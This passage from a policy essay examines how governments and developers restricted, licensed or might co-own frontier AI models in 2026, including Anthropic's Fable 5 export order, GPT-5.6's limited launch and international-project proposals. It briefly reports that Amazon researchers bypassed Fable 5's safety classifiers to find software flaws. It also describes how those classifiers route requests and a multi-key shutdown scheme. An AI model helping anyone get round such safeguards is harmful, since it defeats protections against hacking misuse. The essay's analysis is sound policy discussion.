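The Chinese government has nevertheless let its developers compete and give away their best-known models. The Pentagon, for example, can run Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the Chinese government cannot recall the copies.

Moonshot and its competitors have commercial reasons to release open-weight models. Foreign businesses that wouldn't send their data to a Chinese company can run these models on their own computers, which saves the developer's scarce chips. The state also gains, because free Chinese models spread the country's technology abroad and push down the prices that American developers can charge. A State Council plan published in August 2025 encourages open-source AI.

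China's policy is some evidence against the claim that no state will leave a decisive technology to private firms, since few governments could take control more easily. Aschenbrenner could reply that Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't decisive. It trails the best American models, so keeping it secret would withhold little that the United States doesn't already have. The Chinese government would have much more reason to stop a release if a Chinese developer took the lead, or if a model became dangerous enough to threaten the state. It could do so by instructing a handful of companies, and foreign customers counting on the next free model would have to keep using the last one.

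## How access to the strongest models was restricted in 2026

The US government has no general power to approve AI models before companies sell them, but in June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter that forced two models off the market. Developers delayed the general release of two other leading models that year. In April Anthropic chose to give one only to selected partners, and in late June OpenAI limited access to the other at the White House's request.

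### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but decided not to put it on general sale because it was too good at hacking. In the announcement, which Stratechery quotes, the company wrote that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other models to become as capable before long, and wanted the people who maintain important software to fix such flaws before attackers could use those models to find and exploit them.

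The company called this effort Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, plus Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model generated, but it also promised up to $100 million of free use. Split equally among the first 50 or so organisations, that would be nearly $2 million each, so some may have paid very little.

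Thompson gives two commercial explanations for the limited release, a shortage of chips and protection from distillation, and both are compatible with the security reason. It is harder to believe that Anthropic wanted to keep the model's advantages for itself, because Google, which trains competing frontier models, was one of the partners.

Anthropic said from the start that it hoped to sell models this strong widely once it had better safeguards, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. About two months later, on 9 June, it released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened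 in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity classifiers removed, went only to Glasswing partners. Both versions cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

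The order didn't forbid Americans in the United States to use the two models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check customers' nationality in that time. Its older models stayed on sale.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government was trying to block Fable 5 for Americans too, and used export controls because they were the tool it had. It cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. That condition would be odd if the government were worried only about foreign customers.

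The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

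Lutnick's stated reason was broader. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). The department may have had evidence beyond Amazon's report, but if the report was the main evidence, withdrawing Fable 5 did little for security, because hackers could get the same help from models still on sale.

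### Whether access to a model is an export

The department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials privately inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching foreign military intelligence. The department regularly sends such "is informed" letters to stop chip shipments to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

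It is doubtful that selling access to a model counts as exporting it. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays where it is and only the answer crosses the border. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, but only if it reveals the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department itself said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power.

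The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training a copy of a model on enough of its answers. If a Chinese company can do this, selling the answers gives away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. Distillation would also be a better justification for an order against companies that run thousands of fraudulent accounts than for one against every foreigner.

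Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for his evidence and his conditions for restoring access. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asked whether the department had followed the 2018 act's procedure for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Kessler later said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that orders issued by letter didn't require such a review. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little time to decide whether access is an export.

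### How access returned

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and restored access for the company's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his letter he kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained off the market, so officials evidently trusted a list of approved users more than they trusted the classifiers.

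On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or if "circumstances change". Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no hearing or appeal.

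Anthropic also agreed to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for testing them. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but flags more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July at the same price per token, and it refused slightly more of customers' requests than before.

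### GPT-5.6

By then OpenAI had also restricted a model, GPT-5.6, after two White House offices asked it to limit the launch while the administration worked out how to test new models for security risks. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected to need government approval for each customer.

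On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access to GPT-5.6 (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The strongest version, Sol, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The restriction also covered two cheaper versions, although OpenAI described one, Terra, as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which was already available.

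The concern was again hacking. OpenAI said that Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own, and that it was better at helping people repair software than at attacking it.

OpenAI complied, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that government approval of customers shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from businesses, programmers, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest route to a general release. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model further, with OpenAI's engineers in Washington to answer questions, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July.

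Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, because it was worried about having enough chips. Instead, from 20 July it included the model in its more expensive plans. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model.

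The table compares the restrictions. The sample job is the one used earlier, in which a model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000.

| Model | Who restricted it | Who had access meanwhile | Price of the sample job | Time until general sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | More than 50 organisations, later about 200 | $3.75 | About two months, when Fable 5 replaced it |
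| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Nobody | $1.50 | 18 days until the controls ended |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then also the Commerce Department | Nobody from 12 to 26 June, then approved organisations | $1.50 | Never on general sale |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About 20 companies | $0.80 | 13 days |

The public had to wait weeks or months before it could buy the strongest models that developers announced, or versions of them with extra safeguards. The waits got shorter, but that is weak evidence of a trend because they ended for different reasons. Anthropic needed time to build classifiers and then had to satisfy the Commerce Department, while OpenAI had to wait for officials to finish testing.

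### The executive order and the secret framework

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, before either government restriction. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

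An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Open-weight models are about three months behind, so a 90-day wait could use up most of the time before a new model has a cheap equivalent, if open-weight developers can catch up without copying it.

The order doesn't specify what happens if the testers haven't finished after 30 days or disagree with the developer. On paper, the developer can go ahead, because the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

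The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress argues that the government now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can buy it, and that these powers together amount to licensing. No developer can treat the framework as voluntary after what happened to Fable 5. Kessler similarly told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure.

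In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee takes the restriction of GPT-5.6 as evidence that the June letter was not a punishment aimed only at Anthropic. Anthropic's existing legal fight with the Pentagon could have explained the letter, but OpenAI had no such dispute with the government.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. Keeping the framework secret also makes it hard for the public to detect favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who counts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It has no evidence that anything like this has happened.

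The administration denies that it licenses models. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that any testing or meetings with the government are voluntary.

The official is right about the order, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 without a licence. The power the government used in June is better described as a veto, which lets a company sell without prior permission until someone stops it. Even so, a developer that could lose its best product on 90 minutes' notice will probably ask officials first. A veto may be worse for customers than a licence requirement, because they can lose a model they have already built into their business. Lawyers at Spencer Fane advise companies to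 provide for this in their contracts and to have a substitute model ready.

It is unclear how often the government has used its influence since July. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials approved those launches beforehand or had no objection.

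### What customers can buy in December 2026

Anyone can now buy Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 is a less restricted version of the same underlying model, but only approved cybersecurity teams and life scientists can use it. Access to it depends on who the customer is and what the work involves. The two versions have the same price, and the sample job costs $1.20 on either, about a third of what it cost on Mythos Preview in April.

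Most customers lose very little by using Fable instead of Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos on a test of scientific research. The difference between the models matters much more to a company that wants to test its own defences by attacking them. Such a company can now apply to a verification programme, whereas in April Anthropic chose the partners.

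### Why a stronger system might not follow the same path

Anthropic could sell Fable 5 because it could separate most dangerous requests from ordinary ones. If fewer than 5 per cent of sessions trigger a classifier, the company can send the flagged requests to a weaker model and still have a valuable product. This would be much harder with a model that was dangerous because it could do AI research, since requests for AI research are very difficult to tell from ordinary programming.

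Competition also helped bring the models back. Anthropic's best argument against the June order was that other models could do the same things. A developer far ahead of its rivals couldn't make that argument. A government would have more reason to keep that developer's model off the market, and customers would have nothing similar to switch to while they waited. The developer also wouldn't have to keep its best model in its subscriptions to match a competing model like GPT-5.6.

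The events of 2026 are even less informative about models that developers keep to themselves. Developers had announced every model in the table and hoped to sell it in some form. A stronger model that a company kept in-house without telling anyone would not appear there.

Anthropic's drug research shows how a developer can gain a private advantage from a safety restriction even while it sells the model. At the June launch, the company reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of its own scientists' drug-design work about ten times faster. Nine of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong candidates, which Anthropic was investigating. Most biology questions that customers put to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 instead, so a drug company without special access couldn't buy the help that Anthropic's scientists were getting. Anthropic had a serious safety reason for the restriction, because the same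 skills could help someone design a dangerous virus, and it planned to admit selected biology researchers within weeks. But an outsider would have trouble telling whether a developer had restricted biology for safety or to get ahead in drug design.

The voluntary framework would do little about a model that a developer never planned to release, because the government gets its 30 days of access before a release. The test for a covered frontier model also measures hacking ability, so a model that excelled at inventing drugs or trading shares might not qualify. Export controls could apply even to unreleased models. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a similar order against an in-house model would stop a developer's foreign researchers from working with it, even if the company had no customers to cut off.

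## Government shareholdings and jointly owned projects

A government that doesn't want to run an AI developer can still own part of it. It might accept a few per cent of the shares and collect dividends, or take half and vote on what the company does. Several governments could also own a project together. AI would probably stay on sale under most of these arrangements, but who sets the terms and which countries can buy would differ.

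### The American proposals of 2026

In June President Trump told reporters that the US government might take shares in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which he said "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The idea seems to have come from OpenAI. Quartz reports that Altman first suggested it to the administration in 2025. Under the proposal, AI companies would donate shares to a public wealth fund, which would pass the returns to American citizens.

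In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. Deutscher (2026) calculates in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that the shares would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman wanted the other leading developers to give 5 per cent too. Anthropic's 5 per cent would be worth $75 billion at the price of its November share sale.

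Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much, and his plan wouldn't require the companies' consent. The bill he introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent, payable in shares, on every company with AI sales of at least $200 million a year. A company like Google would have to split off its AI business, so that the public would own half of that business only. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seven commissioners would manage the shares. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. The think tank American Action Forum notes that the commission would cast all the votes attached to the shares and choose its representatives on each company's board.

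| | OpenAI's reported proposal | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the holding | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| How the government gets the shares | As a gift | Through a compulsory tax |
| Who would hold them | A public wealth fund | A Treasury fund run by seven commissioners |
| Voting rights | Unknown | Full votes and seats on the board |
| Payments to the public | Unknown | About $1,000 a person in the first year |

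Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with $7 trillion of shares and pay out 5 per cent a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends to provide that $350 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. Some of the other companies are very profitable, but paying dividends would leave them with less money to buy chips.

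Neither plan seems to have got far. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless passed by then. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. OpenAI's plan may also need an act of Congress. Sanders and Altman met but remained far apart on the size of the public's share, according to Newsday (2026). IANS (2026) reported in late August that no details of Trump's talks with the companies had become public as of July.

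The size of the government's stake is a poor guide to how much control it would have over sales. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government received a "golden share", which lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions. A golden share in OpenAI could let officials veto a launch, or sales to foreigners, even if the government owned no other shares. Owning half of Anthropic's ordinary shares might not give the government control, because the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, which would leave the government with about 25 per cent. Sanders's bill would take half of each company's equity "in exact proportion" to its existing shares, but it is hard to see how the Treasury could take half of a single share like the founders'.

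### A state that profits from sales

A government that owns part of a developer has a reason to let it sell widely. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, so the government would gain from helping the company grow. A large state shareholding is compatible with open sale. The US government is Intel's largest shareholder, with 10 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, and Intel still sells chips to ordinary customers.

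A small shareholding would add little to the incentive the government already has through tax. If a developer earns an extra $1 billion in taxable profit in the United States, the federal government collects $210 million at the 21 per cent corporate rate. A 5 per cent shareholding would entitle it to about $40 million of the remainder, and a 50 per cent shareholding to $395 million. OpenAI's proposal would therefore change the government's interests much less than Sanders's would.

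Shareholders also gain from profits that don't come from selling access. If a developer kept its model in-house and used it to profit from financial trading, a government that owned shares would receive part of those profits. Owning shares therefore gives officials a reason to resist a security agency that wants to stop profitable sales, but they wouldn't need to insist on selling when the developer could earn more another way.

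Sanders's commissioners would have aims besides profit. Under the bill, they would have to promote worker welfare and public safety, and Sanders wants them to be able to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. They might vote against selling a model to companies that planned to replace their staff with it. But those companies could be some of the best customers, and losing their business would reduce the payments to the public.

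The same financial interest could make the government a worse regulator, a conflict that Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a new safety rule cut Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value by 10 per cent, a government with 5 per cent of the shares would lose $7.5 billion, and one with half would lose $75 billion. Officials would see the loss in the share price the same day, but nobody could identify an accident that the rule had prevented.

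Competition would cost the government money too. In the earlier price example, competition between two equally good developers lowers the price of a $10 job to its $1 running cost, so the government's shares in them would earn nothing. If the developers stop undercutting each other and charge almost $10, a government that owns half of both earns nearly $4.50 a job. The commissioners would have to promote both "fair competition" and "financial solvency", but they couldn't fully do both in this case.

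Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want protection, which a fund might give them against regulation and Chinese competitors. If so, customers who now use cheap Chinese models would have the most to lose. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Zuckerman describes, has much less reason to protect any one company. It invests oil money in thousands of businesses worldwide, so a rule that hurts one of them hardly affects the fund. Sanders's fund would own only AI companies and could never sell them.

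A developer could also promise to share its profits without giving anyone shares. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company commits in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profit. For example, it might promise 20 per cent of any annual profit above $1 trillion, so a profit of $1.5 trillion would bring the public $100 billion. The company would still decide who could buy its AI, and could even keep the model in-house and pay what it promised out of the profits from using it.

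### Open Global Investment

People outside the United States could also share in the profits. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that private companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide buy their shares. The companies' home country would regulate them but promise not to take them over. He thinks the present arrangement is already roughly like this. Anthropic's share sale in November brought it closer to his proposal.

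In one version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", leads the field. Bostrom imagines three classes of share, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might go only to founders or to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could also invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent each. The US government might help AGI Corp get ahead by subsidising it or letting it buy its competitors. In the other version, several companies compete, as they do now. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions, but customers would probably get lower prices from the second.

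AGI Corp would decide what to sell, to whom and at what price, subject to the host government's veto. Shareholders would get profits and votes but no right to use the AI. Bostrom accepts that the host might restrict sales to other countries and even keep the best systems from its own citizens. Under such restrictions, a Brazilian pension fund could own shares in AGI Corp while nobody in Brazil could buy its best systems.

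Bostrom argues that this would still be better for most of the world than a Manhattan-style American project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of about 0.96.

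The gap is small, and the calculation assumes that AGI Corp's owners would resemble shareholders in general, but founders and early investors would own far more of it than they own of the average company. Some people think those founders and investors made the world more dangerous by building AGI and shouldn't be rewarded with a vast fortune and extra influence over the future. Bostrom's model allows governments to tax such fortunes heavily but not to confiscate them, and taxes wouldn't reduce the founders' votes.

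A better argument for the model is that it divides power. AGI Corp could do nothing important unless both its directors and the host government agreed, whereas a state project needs only the state's approval. This would make it harder for a president to use AGI to seize power. It also means that either the directors or the government could refuse to sell to a customer.

Bostrom hopes that foreign investors would be less inclined to race against or sabotage a company they partly owned. He concedes that this wouldn't be enough today to make America's rivals give up their own AI projects. A Chinese fund with 20 per cent of AGI Corp would profit from its success, but China would still depend on Washington for permission to use the technology.

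Another option is a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, which its member countries fund and run together. Bostrom thinks such a project would be fairer than an American one, but slow to set up and very expensive. It would also be hard to keep secret, since its staff would come from all over the world. Spies are much less of a problem at CERN because its physicists want to publish what they find.

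### What would stop the host from seizing the company

Investors would pay little for shares in AGI Corp if they expected the US government to confiscate it. As protection, Bostrom suggests that the government could promise in treaties not to nationalise the company, and that the company could keep some of its data centres and a copy of its weights abroad. Powerful Americans would also own shares, and he expects them to defend their property.

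He also suggests giving other countries the power to switch off the company's American data centres. For example, nine countries could each hold a secret digital key and use it to send regular signed messages, and the data centres would run only while messages from at least four countries kept arriving. Any six countries could then shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but no country could do it alone.

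These protections look weaker for software than for the mines and oil wells on which Bostrom models some of them. A government that copies the weights from one American data centre has the whole model, however many copies are abroad, whereas seizing half of an oil company's wells gives it only that half. The digital keys are meant to deal with this, but the US government would have to accept them beforehand, and it could move the copied weights to its own computers, which wouldn't need the messages. Wealthy shareholders might also not resist if the government paid them a fair price.

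Even if investors were perfectly protected, the host government could still block sales, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. Bostrom leaves it this power so that it can stop dangerous sales. Private companies would then sell the AI with the state's permission, and foreigners would receive some of the profits.

### An international project modelled on Intelsat

Foreign governments would have more say over sales if they ran the project together. The usual precedent is Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they had invested and how much they used the network. The United States started with 61 per cent, but its share fell as other countries joined and used the satellites more. A second chamber gave each country one vote, however small its share.

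Intelsat sold its services commercially and paid its members a return. Its 1971 agreement committed it to serving all areas of the world without discrimination. That commitment was fairly easy to keep, because a satellite telephone link doesn't help the customer build a rival satellite or a weapon. Intelsat never had a complete monopoly, since the Soviet Union and its allies built their own network, Intersputnik.

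Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Taiwan is just as essential, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI and would own the resulting models.

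Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Forethought wants this monopoly mainly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. Members would have to negotiate a permanent agreement to replace this temporary one within five years of the first AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Private developers could still train models below a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, roughly 50 times what GPT-4 needed. Above that limit, they would need permission and would have to show that the model couldn't do much AI research by itself. Customers might therefore still be able to buy weaker models from several sellers, but the strongest from only one.

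The United States would have to give up some control to join the project. In return, it would share the cost with the other founders, who would also secure its supply of chips. The other founders could also apply pressure. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought admits that such threats seem far-fetched today. It thinks the project would be more likely if American leaders expected an intelligence explosion, but that they will probably see AI as more like electricity or the internet.

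### Who could buy from the project

Access to the project's models would depend on a country's standing with its members.

| Status of the country | Access to the project's models | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Can buy access to the models the project releases | Can buy the best chips; receives profits and votes in proportion to its investment |
| Non-member in good standing | Can buy access to the models the project releases | Receives a small share of the profits and can trade in products made with AI |
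| Not in good standing | None | No trade related to AI |

To stay in good standing, a country would have to obey the limit on training and refrain from cyberattacks on members. The project's members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A bank in Kenya could buy access as long as Kenya stayed in good standing. The bank might buy it from Anthropic, because the project could let a private company sell its models. If Kenya lost its good standing, the bank would lose access no matter how much it was willing to pay.

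The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would get 10 per cent, and later members and private investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whether a country is in good standing, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block a release.

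The founders' veto is more important than it appears from the voting shares. If private investors bought the whole 23 per cent, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two thirds. Forethought's draft of the treaty omits the rule about the founders' agreement, so it might let the United States decide alone which countries could buy AGI.

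In Forethought's summary of the plan, countries in good standing get "cheap restricted API access", but the draft treaty lets them buy access without limiting the price. The project's members would profit from charging more, and customers could not buy comparable models from anyone else.

The profits reserved for countries in good standing wouldn't make up for a high price. These countries would split half of their 10 per cent equally and the other half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with a hundredth of the world's people would own about 0.08 per cent of the project. If the project earned $1 trillion a year, that country would receive around $760 million, or about $9 a person.

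## What each outcome predicts about access, prices and share values

Anyone who tried to buy the world's best AI model would learn a lot about which of the five outcomes had occurred. For each outcome, the table lists what the buyer would find and one observation that would count against that outcome. Running cost includes what the chips could have earned in another use.

| Outcome | Who gets the best model | Price compared with running cost | How long the best internal model stays unsold | What foreign buyers get | What would count against it |
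|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale by competing firms | Anyone who pays | Slightly above | Weeks or a few months | The same access at the same price | Several developers have equally good models, but prices stay far above running cost |
| Sale by one dominant firm | Anyone who pays, once the firm releases it | Far above | As long as an older model sells well | The same access, perhaps at a different price | Customers leave for a rival when the price rises |
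| A model kept in-house | Only the developer | No price, because it isn't for sale | As long as the developer's lead lasts | Goods and services made with the model | The developer sells the model while still far ahead |
| Private sale under state permission | Customers the government allows | Slightly above with several approved sellers, far above with one | Until officials are satisfied | Later access than domestic buyers, or none | A developer ignores officials' objections and goes on selling |
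| A state or multi-state project | The governments in charge | Whatever they choose, possibly below | Possibly years | Access for allies or members, perhaps nothing for others | Governments buy their best model from a company on ordinary terms |

### Prices and foreign buyers

The price column follows from the earlier example of a $10 job that costs $1 to run, where closer competition brought the price nearer to $1. A government could create a monopoly by approving only one seller, even if five other developers had equally good models. A state project needn't cover its costs, so it might give hospitals free access and charge foreign companies as much as they would pay.

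Outsiders rarely know a developer's running costs. But Anthropic reportedly kept 40 per cent of its 2025 revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, so customers paid about $1.67 for each dollar of those costs. That markup looks more like competition than monopoly, though a monopolist whose customers could easily do without its model might charge a similar one.

The price's response to an equally good rival would be more revealing. In November Anthropic cut its price by 20 per cent, five days after Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the Fable model Anthropic was then selling. Either competition or a fall in running costs would explain the cut.

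A developer that keeps its best model in-house may still sell an older one. Its customers would then see the same apps and price lists as before, and would have trouble distinguishing this from open sale unless they knew a better model existed.

Foreign buyers might be the first to notice if AI sales began to require government permission. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Claude Mythos 5 on 30 June, Anthropic could release the model to American organisations, but it still had to work with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones (MLex, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst who expected such controls to push foreign customers towards AI from their own countries. China has its own AI, but Linthicum thought Europe had no real alternative.

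### Why a delay is weak evidence

Several observations that seem to support one outcome are consistent with all five. Token prices can fall no matter who controls the best model, because engineers keep finding cheaper ways to run older models. Spending on chips would rise whether AI was sold in a competitive market, kept by a secretive developer or built in a government project. A developer might show officials a new model early because the officials could block it or because they are good customers.

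A long wait between finishing a model and selling it is just as ambiguous on its own. The developer might be testing the model's safety, waiting for chips, using the model for its own profit or waiting for officials to review it.

| Reason for the delay | What else should be true | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | The developer limits its own employees' use too, or sells a version with the dangerous abilities blocked | Safeguards that work |
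| Scarce computing power | Smaller models go on sale on time, and the developer sells a little of the large one at a high price | More chips |
| Withholding for profit | The developer's own products, trading or research improve much faster than its customers' | A rival with an equally good model |
| State review | Other developers with similar models also wait, even for models that need few chips | A decision by officials |

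OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 fits state review best, even if we ignore the White House's request. The restriction also covered two cheaper versions, one of them about as capable as a model already on sale, so neither a chip shortage nor a new danger explains it well. Claude Mythos Preview is harder to classify. Its high price fits a chip shortage, while Anthropic's choice of software maintainers as customers fits a worry about hacking. Both reasons could apply, and a developer with both would delay a wider release until it had dealt with each.

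The most useful facts, such as when employees began using a model and how many chips they used to run it, are usually private. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it has to report its revenue every quarter, so a large income from financial trading would eventually appear in those reports. Faster research wouldn't, because it brings in no revenue until the company sells or uses the results.

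### The gap between internal and public models

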